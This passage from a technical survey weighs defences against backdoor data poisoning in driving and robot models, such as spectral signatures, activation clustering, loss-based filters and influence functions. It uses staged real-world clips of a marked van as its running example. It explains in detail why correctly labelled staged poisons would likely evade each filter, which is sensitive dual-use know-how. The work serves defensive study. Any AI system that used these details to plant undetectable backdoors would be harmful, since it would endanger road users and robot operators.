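| Han and colleagues | Fine-pruning: remove the model's least active units, then retrain it briefly | The backdoor survived until the model also failed on clean images |
| Han and colleagues | Smooth the image to undo hidden edits | The cones remained |
| Liao and colleagues | Retrain on clean images for 50 passes | Attack success fell from 74% to 64% |
| Liao and colleagues | Remove units from the model | Attack success and clean accuracy fell together |
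| Liao and colleagues | Three detectors of generated images | Each caught less than 3% of the poisons |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Limit unusually large training updates and add noise | Attack success fell from 91% to 89% on one model and from 79% to 74% on another |
| Guo and colleagues | Fine-pruning; image compression | The attack remained effective, according to the researchers |

The detectors of generated images are the closest to a data filter, since they score images one at a time. They wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of clean images but caught fewer than 3% of poisoned ones, so they may have flagged clean images at a higher rate than poisoned ones. One of them caught 59% of the poisons on CULane from an older attack, which overlaid a mud-like pattern on the road. Liao and colleagues suspect that at least one of the others did badly because it hadn't been tuned for driving images.

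Tuning a detector that looks for edits wouldn't help against staged clips, because they contain none. The detector should flag them about as often as other genuine recordings, so removing the flagged clips would leave the poisoning rate about the same.

Removing parts of the model works no better, because the model seems to stop working before the backdoor is gone. When Liao and colleagues removed 200 units, clean accuracy fell from 74% to 69% and attack success fell from 74% to 62%. With 300 units removed, clean accuracy was 54% and attack success was 43%.

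One reason for the lack of filter tests is that many backdoor defences assume a classifier, a model that picks one label from a short list. Han and colleagues set aside two well-known defences because a lane detector has no classes. Spectral signatures and activation clustering have the same problem. Both compare clips that share a label, but two drivers' paths are almost never identical, so a defender has to decide which paths count as the same before running either filter.

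### What carries over to staged clips

None of these six studies trained a model on unaltered recordings with honest labels. *Bait and Switch* (2020), an older experiment by Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, comes closer. It considers a traffic-light classifier that keeps learning as the car drives through a new city. The attacker changes the surroundings of the lights without altering the lights or the labels, and the classifier learns to rely on the wrong cue. However, the classifier is a small model that adapts during the drive rather than learning from a fleet's stored recordings.

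The only other close comparison is Dao and colleagues' face test, in which photographs labeled with the correct name usually had no effect. These two results suggest that correctly labeled data can teach a model a false cue but often doesn't.

The studies with edited data show that driving and robot models can learn to attach a behaviour to a rare object, a posture or a manoeuvre, sometimes from very few examples. This makes staged attacks plausible, but they would probably succeed less often than the attacks in these studies. A model trained to output a left-hand bend for a picture of a right-hand one can fit that label only by using the cones. A model doesn't need the marking on the staged van to predict the braking, because the blocked road already explains it.

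Honest labels also limit what an attacker can teach. In a staged clip, the driver or operator does something sensible, such as braking, and the attack makes the model repeat it in the wrong place. An attacker cannot make a vehicle vanish from a lidar scan in this way, because an honest label includes every vehicle that is plainly there. Trajectory prediction gives the attacker the most freedom, because any path that someone can drive becomes an honest label.

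It's harder to judge whether 100 staged clips in a million would be enough. The lowest poisoning rate in these experiments was about 0.3% (one episode in 321), roughly thirty times the example fleet's 0.01%. But 100 clips is more than the 20 images that misdirected the lane detectors or the three episodes that froze the robot arm. A defender who relies on the low rate for protection assumes that the share of poisons matters more than their number, and none of these studies tested that on a dataset of a million clips.

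## Filtering by learned features: spectral signatures and activation clustering

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both compare the feature vectors of many clips, so they can detect patterns that aren't visible in any single clip. Both methods date from 2018, and researchers still test new attacks against them.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) considers mislabelled poisons. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to pictures of planes and labels them "bird". Nothing else in the pictures suggests a bird, so training pushes the network to respond strongly to the mark. The marked planes' activations in the network's inner layers are then far from those of real birds.

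The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisons in a class. The procedure is then:

1. Train a model on all the data, poisons included.
2. Take every example with a given label and record its feature vector from one of the later layers.
3. Subtract the average vector of the class from each of them.
4. Find the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most, called the top singular vector.
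5. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the guessed number of poisons.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new model from scratch on what is left.

If $R(x_i)$ is the feature vector of example $i$, $\bar{R}$ the class average and $v$ the top singular vector, the score is

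$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose, for example, that ten clips have the label "brake" and each feature vector has two numbers. Four ordinary clips are at (0, 1), four more are at (0, −1), and two poisons are at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0). The variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 0.8 along the second, so the filter scores clips along the first. Each ordinary clip scores 1 and each poison scores 16. A defender who guessed that there were two poisons removes three clips, the two poisons and one ordinary clip.

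If the ordinary clips move to (0, 3) and (0, −3) and the poisons stay where they were, the variance along the second coordinate rises to 7.2, so the filter scores clips along that coordinate instead. Each ordinary clip scores 9 and each poison scores 0, so the filter removes three ordinary clips and no poisons. In driving data, the difference between day and night could easily have this effect.

The method worked well on the poisons it was designed for. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 in each of ten classes, and added 250 or 500 mislabelled poisons to one class. For clean birds alone, the two largest singular values, which measure the spread along the top two directions, were close, at 1,194 and 1,116. Adding marked planes labelled as birds raised the first to 1,613 but the second only to 1,207, so the poisons determined the top direction. After filtering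 and retraining, the backdoors worked about as rarely as in a model trained on clean data, and accuracy stayed at 92–93%.

The filter worked best against the strongest backdoors. It removed all 250 poisons in a run where the trigger worked 99.8% of the time, but missed 57 of 250 in a run where the trigger worked only 74% of the time. This is a bad sign for filtering staged clips. The blocked road already explains the braking, so training is much less likely to amplify the marking on the van. If the staged clips' features do differ from those of other clips, it may be only because the scene is unusual.

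The method also removes examples from every class, even those without poisons. With a guess of 250 poisons, it removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are clean, about 7% of the clean data. Losing them did little harm in CIFAR-10 because each class has thousands of similar pictures.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the filter is sure to work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisons in the class, and let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average feature vectors of the clean examples and the poisons. Let $\sigma$ be a limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. The filter can separate the groups if

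$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here, "separate" means that some cut-off along the top direction has fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples beyond it and fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisons short of it. Taking the square root gives the distance needed between the two averages:

| Poisons in the class | Distance between the averages |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ |
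| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.01% | 245σ |

The required distance grows as poisons become rarer, for two reasons. The first is that the poisons have to determine the top direction. They add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2$ to the variance along the line between the averages, an amount that is tiny when $\varepsilon$ is. If the clean clips have standard deviation $\sigma$ in some other direction and hardly vary along this line, poisons at a rate of 0.01% must be about $100\sigma$ away before this line becomes the top direction.

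The other reason is that only a few clean examples can be allowed beyond the cut-off. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a share $\sigma^2/t^2$ of the data lies further than $t$ from the average, whatever the data's distribution. Lowering that bound to one in ten thousand requires a cut-off of 100σ.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may work at much shorter distances. In data that follow a bell curve, fewer than one example in ten thousand lies more than 4σ from the average. But driving data probably don't follow a bell curve, because genuine rare clips also lie far from ordinary ones.

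Tran and colleagues call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary. Their version for a finite dataset uses 10, which raises the last figure in the table to 316σ. That version also requires a number of examples proportional to the length of the feature vector divided by $\varepsilon$, times a logarithm. For vectors of 1,000 numbers and a poisoning rate of 0.01%, that is more than a hundred million clips, ignoring a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. The example fleet has one million clips, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

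### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). The defender again trains a model on the whole dataset and groups the feature vectors by label, then compresses each vector to a few numbers. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters. It starts with two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

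The algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender has to judge whether the split means anything. One clue is size, since poisons should form the smaller cluster. Another is shape, which the silhouette score measures. For an example whose average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ to the other cluster, the score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means the split is close to arbitrary. For example, $a=0.1$ and $b=1.1$ give a score of 0.91.

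Large natural differences cause the same trouble here as in spectral signatures. K-means picks the split that leaves the least variation within clusters. Separating a share $p$ of the examples, at a distance $\Delta$ from the rest, removes $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ of the variance. Suppose a class of 20,000 clips, half recorded by day and half by night, contains 100 staged clips. The staged clips would have to be about seven times as far from the rest as the day clips are from the night clips before k-means split them off instead.

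Hayase, Kong and colleagues designed SPECTRE (2021), a successor to spectral signatures, to deal with this problem. It estimates how clean examples vary, using statistical methods that a minority of poisons can't distort much. It then rescales the feature vectors so that every direction has about the same spread. The difference between day and night no longer dominates, which makes a compact group of poisons easier to find, along with any other compact group, such as 50 clips of one rare event.

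### Grouping clips when the label is a path

When the labels are paths, a defender can group similar paths and treat each group as a class. Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) did this with k-means in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, but to help human inspectors rather than to remove clips automatically.

The number of groups involves a trade-off. Suppose the example fleet divides its million clips into equal groups, all 100 staged clips fall into one group, and the defender runs spectral signatures, guessing 100 poisons per group. The filter then removes 150 clips from every group.

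| Groups | Clips in each | Staged share of its group | Distance in the proven condition | Clips removed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 245σ | 150 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 35σ | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 8σ | 150,000 |

Smaller groups make the staged clips easier to separate, and it helps further that $\sigma$ usually shrinks when the clips in a group are more alike. But the filter discards 15% of the dataset with 1,000 groups, and even with 50 groups it removes at least 7,400 clean clips. Many of those would probably be among the 10,000 genuine rare clips, since unusual clips tend to lie far from the average.

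Messaoud and colleagues altered recorded paths in nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore, so that a vehicle braked or curved to the right whenever another vehicle performed a trigger manoeuvre. They calculated how many paths an inspector would have to view for a 99% chance of seeing at least one altered path. If half the paths in a cluster are altered, seven random picks are enough, because the chance that all seven are unaltered is $0.5^7$, or about 0.8%. Across all clusters, the inspector would have to view fewer than 200 of 9,041 samples, even at a poisoning rate of 5%.

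That total is less impressive than it seems because, at a rate of 5%, an inspector who picks 90 samples at random from the whole dataset has the same 99% chance. The calculation also uses the true share of altered paths in each cluster, which a real inspector wouldn't know.

Clustering doesn't much reduce the number of clips to inspect in the example fleet either, unless the inspector can skip most of the groups. A random sample needs about 45,000 clips for a 99% chance of including a staged one. If the company has 1,000 groups and the staged clips make up 10% of one of them, 44 clips from that group give the same chance. But if the inspector doesn't know which group it is, they have to view 44 clips from each, or 44,000 in total. An inspector who views only the groups with hard braking could save a lot of work.

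Clustering may still help the inspector see a pattern. In a random sample of 45,000 clips, four or five would show the marked van, scattered among thousands of unrelated scenes. In a sample of 44 from the right group, about four would show it, and the inspector might notice the repetition. Messaoud and colleagues assume that a person can recognise a malicious path on sight, but a single staged clip contains nothing to recognise, so the inspector has to rely mainly on seeing the same van again.

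Their study also tested a simpler check, which compares paths with a map and measures the share that leave the road. In clean data, 5% of paths did. With planted curves, the share rose to 9% at a poisoning rate of 10% and to about 17% at a rate of 30%. With planted braking, it stayed below 5%, so the check missed that attack. It would also miss staged clips, because a real vehicle drove the path and stayed on the road.

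In one attack by Messaoud and colleagues, the trigger was merely a vehicle in a certain position, and the model struggled to learn the planted response without also getting worse on clean data. They suggest this was because many ordinary clips had a vehicle in that position and no such response. The example fleet has no clips of the marked van parked, and filling that empty cell with clips of drivers passing the parked van might weaken a staged backdoor in the same way.

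For a robot arm, the groups might be tasks, or stages of a task such as reaching, grasping and releasing. Messaoud and colleagues tested only vehicle paths, so how well grouping works for robot actions remains an open question.

### Tests closest to staging

The tests of these filters that are closest to staged real-world poisoning use either correct labels or real objects in the training pictures, but in each one the researchers altered either the pictures or the labels.

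*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) tested spectral signatures on poisons with correct labels and no visible trigger. The tests used ten pairs of ImageNet classes. In each pair, one class contained 800 clean pictures and 100 slightly altered ones. The attack cut the models' average accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 99% to 44%.

The filter removed the 135 pictures with the highest scores. Although the researchers specified which class to search, it found none of the 100 poisons in eight of the ten pairs. It found 8 in another pair and 55 in the last. Removing 135 of the 900 pictures at random would have caught about 15, so the filter did worse than chance in nine pairs. It fails in the same way on the second version of the ten-clip example, where the poisons are near the average along the chosen direction.

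Saha and colleagues blame the failure on the lack of separation between poisons and clean pictures. An attacker who can edit recordings can make the poisons' features resemble those of clean pictures. In their main experiments, Saha and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. The feature vectors came from the fixed layers below, so training couldn't amplify the trigger there. A company that adds a new output layer to a fixed image encoder would have the same problem, even with staged clips that nobody has edited.

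Wenger and colleagues tested both methods on face photographs, where the poisoned images showed real objects but were labeled with the wrong names. Spectral signatures caught 41–45% of the poisons, depending on the object, and retraining without the flagged photographs lowered the attack's success by less than 2%. Activation clustering caught 41–54% of the poisons but had a false-positive rate of 58–74%, so it flagged a larger share of the clean photographs than of the poisoned ones.

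Wenger and colleagues blame the overlap in features, but the proportions in their dataset may also have contributed. They had about 428 clean training photographs of ten people, or roughly 43 per person. Poisoning a quarter of the training set meant adding about 143 photographs, all labeled as the same person. Poisons therefore outnumbered clean photographs by about three to one in that class, but both filters rely on poisons being a minority. The test provides little evidence about how the filters perform when poisons are rare in a class.

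In 2024, Dao and colleagues tested the filters on their slightly altered but correctly labelled photographs, which made up 10% of one person's pictures.

| Filter | Poisons removed | Clean photographs removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 97% | 20% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 73% | 20% | 99.7% |
| Activation clustering | 62% | 16% | 99.7% |

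The percentages fit a total of 37 poisons. If that is right, spectral signatures missed one poison and SPECTRE missed ten, and those ten were enough to keep the attack fully effective. Dao and colleagues suggest that a small subset of the poisons caused most of the attack's effect. In the CIFAR-10 test, 57 poisons remained after filtering, but the backdoor nearly disappeared. A filter's recall therefore doesn't reliably show whether it has stopped an attack, so the defender has to retrain the model and test it. The table covers only one pair of people, so it doesn't show that spectral signatures is generally better than SPECTRE.

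A more recent and broader paper, by Dao and colleagues (2026), covers 15 defences. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE could remove some of the poisons, but they often flagged many clean photographs too. The paper also repeats the baseline with unaltered, correctly named photographs. With 26 to 30 of these, the attack on face recognition never succeeded.

Dao and colleagues searched the feature vectors to find the harmful photographs for the one pair of people where unaltered photographs had worked in the earlier experiments. They added 23 photographs of the target person in sunglasses, averaged the feature vectors of the other person's photographs with sunglasses, and removed the 34 photographs of the target closest to this average. The attack's success rate fell from 61.5% to 6%. When they removed 34 photographs at random instead, it was 70%. Accuracy on clean photographs barely changed.

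At least 11 of the 34 photographs were originals that nobody had planted. Removing them may explain why the attack was less successful than before the researchers planted any. The search's main limitation is that it requires knowing the trigger. If someone at the example fleet became suspicious of the marked van, a similar search could find the other clips that contain it. Spectral signatures and activation clustering have to find the group without that information.

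### When a staged group stands out

A staged group is easiest to find when its clips are very similar to each other, the other clips in the class are fairly uniform, and no genuine event resembles it. Data from a robot arm at a fixed workstation may nearly meet these conditions. The arm's ordinary demonstrations have the same background and nearly the same movements, so 100 episodes with a striped box sliding into view would probably form a distinct cluster. Road scenes vary much more. The 100 clips of the marked van should cluster together because they share a site and a vehicle, but a class of braking clips also contains other compact groups.

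Both filters more readily pick out groups that are large and far from the rest. Under the formula $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, a genuine group of 50 clips adds more variance than the 100 staged ones if it's more than about 1.4 times as far away. Clips of a loose animal or a fallen load could well be that much farther from the rest in the network's features than the staged clips of a van across the road. Spectral signatures would then score the clips along the wrong direction and might miss the staged group entirely.

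Even if the staged clips determine the top direction, the filter may not be able to tell them from genuine clips of the same event. In the earlier example, the vector was (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) for a staged clip and (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) for a lorry stuck across the road. Suppose the ordinary clips in the class are at (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) and are numerous enough that the class average is almost the same. The staged clips then score about 1.28 and the lorry clips about 1.13, far above the ordinary ones. If the class has 50 such lorry clips, a defender who correctly guesses 100 poisons removes 150 clips, which include all the staged and all the genuine ones, leaving no clips of a vehicle across the road for retraining.

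Making the class narrower can reverse the result. Suppose it contains only the 100 staged clips and the 50 genuine ones. The average then lies closer to the staged clips because they are the majority. The genuine clips are twice as far from it as the staged ones, so they score four times as high. Spectral signatures removes the genuine clips first, and activation clustering flags them as the smaller cluster.

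These filters can rank genuine clips as the most suspicious, so a company should check the flagged clips against records from outside the dataset before deleting any.

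## Filtering by training loss

A loss-based filter records the model's loss, or error, on each clip during training, so the defender doesn't need feature vectors. If the label is "brake" and the model gives braking a probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\ln p$. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives braking a 90% chance and about 2.3 if it gives braking a 10% chance. For a predicted path, the loss is typically the average squared distance from the path the driver took.

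Training lowers the loss on most clips, but faster on some than on others. Researchers have used this difference to build two opposite filters. One drops clips whose loss stays high, and the other isolates clips whose loss falls unusually fast.

### Dropping clips whose loss stays high

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, trained models on several kinds of corrupted data. Early in training, the models were more accurate on the clean examples than on the bad ones. The filter based on this observation works as follows:

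1. Choose the share $\alpha$ of the data to keep, such as 95%.
2. Train a model on everything.
3. Compute the loss on every example and keep the share $\alpha$ with the lowest loss.
4. Train on those examples, then go back to step 3 and choose again from the whole dataset.

If $f_\theta(s_i)$ is the loss of a model $\theta$ on example $i$, the aim is to find the model and the set $S$ of kept examples that together give the smallest total:

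$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{S:\,|S|=\alpha n}\ \sum_{i\in S} f_\theta(s_i)$$

Searching every possible set would take far too long, so the procedure alternates between choosing examples and training.

For simple models, Shen and Sanghavi prove that each round brings the model closer to the correct one, up to a small error. The proof assumes that enough of the data is clean, that the defender keeps a smaller fraction of the data than the clean fraction, and that the bad examples have wrong outputs. A staged clip has the right output, so the theorem gives no reason to expect this filter to drop it.

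### Isolating clips whose loss falls fast

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found the opposite. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn, and each time the average loss fell faster on the poisons than on the clean pictures. With six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisons was almost zero after two passes through the data. Their explanation is that a trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the varied appearance of real objects.

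Their method has four steps:

1. Train for 20 passes. Whenever the loss on an example drops below 0.5, push it back up. The loss on poisons falls so fast that they escape this limit.
2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train on the full dataset for another 60 passes to restore accuracy.
4. For the last 20 passes, deliberately raise the loss on the isolated examples, so that the model unlearns the link between trigger and label.

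In a test with a small pasted pattern, the push in the first step raised the share of poisons among the isolated CIFAR-10 pictures from 26% to 100%. Without the push, a low-loss filter does poorly because many clean pictures also reach a low loss if training goes on long enough.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the full method cut the average success rate from 98% to 8% without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. With 1% of the training set poisoned, two attacks that used altered pictures with correct labels succeeded 62% and 54% of the time without the method and almost never with it.

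The method works less well as a filter. When Li and colleagues discarded the isolated 1% and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time, because another 9% of the data was poisoned and remained in the training set. Discarding 20% reduced the attack's success rate to 11%.

Unlearning gave better results, but it would be dangerous with staged clips. Raising the loss on a picture with a pasted pattern teaches the model to ignore the pattern, but doing the same with a staged clip teaches it not to brake for a van across the road. A company should therefore use only the first two steps, to choose clips for review.

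Natural-looking triggers were also harder to remove. An attack that blends its pattern into the whole picture still succeeded 16–25% of the time on three datasets. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the pattern resembles patterns in clean data. A real van would resemble clean data even more closely. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several later methods that refine the isolation step, including one from 2024 that isolates poisons progressively to reduce false positives.

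The two teams probably saw opposite patterns in large part because they used different numbers of poisons. Shen and Sanghavi put 250 poisons into CIFAR-10, while Li and colleagues put in about 5,000. Li and colleagues also found that the loss on poisons fell faster when the poisoning rate was higher. A defender who doesn't know how many poisons there are can't be sure which filter to use.

### Comparing whole loss curves

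BaDLoss avoids this choice by flagging any unusual loss curve, whether it falls quickly or slowly. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues designed it for datasets that several attackers may have poisoned at once (*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, 2024).

The defender needs 250 examples known to be clean, which stay in the training set as references. The model trains for 30 passes, and the defender records the loss on every example after each pass, giving each example a curve of 30 values. Each example's score is the average distance from its curve to the 50 nearest reference curves. The defender removes the 40% of examples with the highest scores and retrains from scratch.

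The tests used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without a defence, then with BaDLoss.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack success, all attacks at once | 81% → 8% | 89% → 10% |
| Average attack success, one attack at a time | 79% → 4% | 74% → 33% |
| Clean accuracy, all attacks at once | 92% → 88% | 97% → 95% |
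| Clean accuracy, one attack at a time | 92% → 85% | 98% → 95% |
| Success of the only correctly labelled attack, on its own | 19% → 20% | 57% → 61% |

BaDLoss didn't help against the attack in the last row, which is the most relevant to staged clips. That attack's success rate did fall when the other attacks were also present, from 45% to 34% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 2% on traffic signs. But the poisons were altered pictures, so the results are only indirect evidence about staging.

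Alex and colleagues also tested a version of Anti-Backdoor Learning that removes the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and retrains. Against single attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 81%, slightly higher than with no defence. The poisoning rates in these tests ranged from 0.05% to 3%, well below the 10% that Li and colleagues used in most of their tests. Alex and colleagues also found that one attack was harder to learn than ordinary pictures at a low poisoning rate but easier at a high one. At some rate in between, its loss curve could look normal and BaDLoss might miss it.

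BaDLoss removes a lot of clean data. In the tests that combined all the attacks, poisons made up 8–10% of the datasets, so removing 40% of the data meant losing at least a third of the clean pictures. In the example fleet, the filter would remove 400,000 clips to find 100 poisoned ones.

Alex and colleagues warn that minority classes may lose the most clean data. The model has few examples of these classes to learn from, so its loss on them can be unstable, and the filter may treat that instability as a sign of poisoning. The choice of reference clips could make this worse. A random sample of 250 clean clips from the example fleet would contain only two or three genuine rare clips, so the filter would compare rare clips almost entirely with ordinary driving. Adding at least 50 verified rare clips to the references would make the comparison fairer, but it might also make the staged clips look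 normal.

### A hundred staged clips and one loose horse

Suppose one of the example fleet's 50 clips of animals on the motorway shows a loose horse, and no other clip does. The loss values below are invented to illustrate how repetition could affect the filters.

| Clips | Loss after 1 pass | After 5 passes | After 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motorway driving | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary town driving | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
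| The 100 staged clips | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| The other 49 animal clips | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| The horse | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The staged clips are nearly identical, so training on one lowers the model's loss on the other 99. Training on other clips does little to lower its loss on the horse clip. A filter that drops every clip with a loss above 1.0 after 30 passes therefore removes the horse clip and keeps all the staged clips.

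Such a filter could strengthen the attack. The fleet has 50 genuine clips of other vehicles across the road, which vary more than the staged ones. If the filter drops 20 of the genuine clips for high loss, the staged share of blocked-road clips rises from 67% to 77%. The model then has fewer examples of braking without the marking.

A low-loss filter picks out motorway clips before staged ones, because the motorway clips have a lower loss after five passes. If there are 300,000 motorway clips, a filter that isolates the lowest 1% takes 10,000 of them and no staged clips. A cut-off of 0.35 catches all 100 staged clips, but it also flags about 3,000 ordinary clips for each staged one. The push used in Anti-Backdoor Learning might not help, because the motorway clips are already below 0.5 after one pass.

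Measuring the drop in loss works better in this example. The loss on the staged clips falls by 2.2 between the first and fifth passes, more than on any other group. But clips from a real depot would show the same drop. A low loss also doesn't show which cue the model uses, so the model might have learned only to brake for a blocked road.

Different conditions could reverse these results. The loss on the staged clips may stay high enough for a high-loss filter to catch them if some drivers brake for the staged van and others swerve, or if the attacker stages only a few clips, each at a different place. If the model has already learned to brake from the genuine blocked-road clips, the staged clips may start with a low loss and show no sharp drop. A high-loss filter would be less likely to remove the horse clip if the fleet had 50 clips of horses. The loss on the horse clip would also fall if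 training went on long enough for the model to memorise it, so the result depends on when the defender measures the loss.

### Rare classes and wrong labels

Accidental labelling errors pose a similar problem, because a mislabelled example and a correctly labelled rare one can both have a high loss. *Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how hard it is to tell mislabelled, ambiguous and rare examples apart.

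Findings differ on whether loss can separate them. Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition*, set three side by side:

- Cao and colleagues found that mislabelled examples in rare classes often have larger losses, and that clean examples in common classes have the smallest.
- Yi, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution*, found that loss doesn't separate clean from mislabelled examples within rare classes.
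- Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Sample Loss Curve to Embrace Noisy and Imbalanced Data*, agreed that the loss at a single moment isn't enough, but found that the whole curve can separate them.

As Ma and colleagues summarise them, the first two findings could both be true, although the researchers call them contradictory and recommend further research. Mislabelled rare examples can have a much higher loss than clean common ones but about the same loss as clean rare ones. To spare edge cases, a filter has to distinguish mislabelled rare examples from clean rare ones.

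Yi and colleagues explain the overlap using hedgehogs as an example. If a dataset has few pictures of hedgehogs, the model may rely heavily on their spines, so a porcupine mislabelled as a hedgehog fits the label as well as a real one. They warn that keeping only low-loss examples could discard most of a rare class. *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data* (2022) likewise reports that existing methods often fail to select the clean examples in rare classes. It describes two alternatives: keeping some high-loss examples, or replacing loss with distance from the centre of the class.

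Jiang and colleagues varied the size of the training steps in cycles and recorded each example's loss. In rare classes, the loss on clean examples rose sharply and then fell quickly, while the loss on mislabelled ones stayed steady at first. This difference could help a company keep genuine rare clips that a simple loss cut-off would discard. It is less likely to expose staged clips, because their labels are correct too.

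Grouping examples by their features can also go wrong. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed Classification Based on Coarse-Grained Leading Forest and Multi-center Loss*, point out that a black swan looks like an error to a model that relies on colour, but not to one that relies on shape. They train the model to rely on features such as shape, then group the examples in each class. One of their rules marks a very small group as errors if its examples also have few close neighbours. That rule could still mark the horse as an error, but it would probably not mark a tight group of 100 staged clips.

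### When more than one action is right

Most of these tests used images with a single correct class. In driving and robotics, several actions may be acceptable, so a high loss may only mean that a driver or operator made a less common choice.

Suppose a box lies in the road and 100 drivers steer around it. Eighty pass one metre to the right and 20 pass one metre to the left. A model that outputs a single path and minimises squared error will predict the average, 0.6 metres to the right. Its loss is 0.16 on each clip of a driver who went right and 2.56 on each clip of a driver who went left. A high-loss filter would remove the clips of the 20 drivers who went left, although they drove just as well.

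Shen and Sanghavi prove a related result for simple models whose data follow several rules. If the model starts close enough to one rule, and the defender keeps a smaller share of the data than the share that follows that rule, the procedure moves the model towards it. In the example of the box, the model could learn to pass on the right and treat all other driving as an error.

Robot demonstrations vary in the same way. One operator may lift a cup by its handle and another by its rim, or two operators may make the same movement at different speeds. The recorded actions then differ at a given moment, which raises the loss even though both demonstrations succeed.

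Some models output several possible paths, and developers can compute the loss from only the path closest to the one the driver took. This lowers the loss when the driver picks one of several common options, but a choice that few drivers make may still have a high loss.

Staged clips can have an advantage over genuine rare events here. When a van suddenly blocks the whole road, drivers have little choice but to brake, so the labels agree and the loss can fall very low. Genuine rare events often leave drivers more choice, which keeps the loss higher.

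There is little evidence from vehicles and robots. In the studies by Li and colleagues and Alex and colleagues, the task closest to driving was classifying traffic signs, where each picture has one right answer. Yu's team used a loss cut-off on robot data but didn't test it against poisons.

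## Filtering by influence on the trained model

Training loss measures how well a model fits a clip, but not what the model learned from it. Influence estimates how much a chosen test result would change if that clip counted slightly more in training. The test result can be anything a defender can compute from the model, such as how hard it brakes in a particular scene.

A company could measure the effect directly by removing a clip, retraining and repeating the test, but the example fleet would need a million training runs to cover every clip. Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model:

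$$\Psi(\hat z, z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat z;\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $z$ is the training clip, $\hat z$ is the test scene, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The test result is $f$, and the loss on the clip is $\ell$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained model. Where it curves gently, changing a parameter raises the loss on the rest of the data only slightly, so a single clip can move that parameter further. To estimate the effect of removing the clip, the defender divides $\Psi$ by the number of training clips and reverses the sign.

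Suppose a driving model has only two parameters. One sets how hard it brakes for a vehicle across the road, and the other how hard it brakes for the marking on the van. Let the curvature be 1 for each parameter, so that $H$ drops out. A staged clip shows both cues and has the loss gradient (−0.2, −0.2), so raising either parameter would lower the loss. A genuine clip of a lorry across the road doesn't contain the marking, so its gradient is (−0.4, 0).

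The defender tries two test scenes. In one, an unmarked vehicle blocks the road, so braking depends only on the first parameter and $\nabla_\theta f$ is (1, 0). In the other, the marked van is parked at the kerb and $\nabla_\theta f$ is (0, 1).

| | Influence on braking for an unmarked vehicle across the road | Influence on braking for the marked van at the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Staged clip | 0.2 | 0.2 |
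| Lorry clip | 0.4 | 0 |

Both clips appear useful in the first scene because braking is correct there. In the second scene, braking is a mistake, and only the staged clip contributes to it.

### Cleaning robot demonstrations

Robot researchers use influence to find demonstrations that make a robot fail. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, score each demonstration by its estimated effect on the robot's success rate. They train the robot on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task several times, and give each attempt a value of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. They then estimate how much each demonstration made the robot's actions more likely. Over $m$ attempts, the score of a demonstration $\xi$ is

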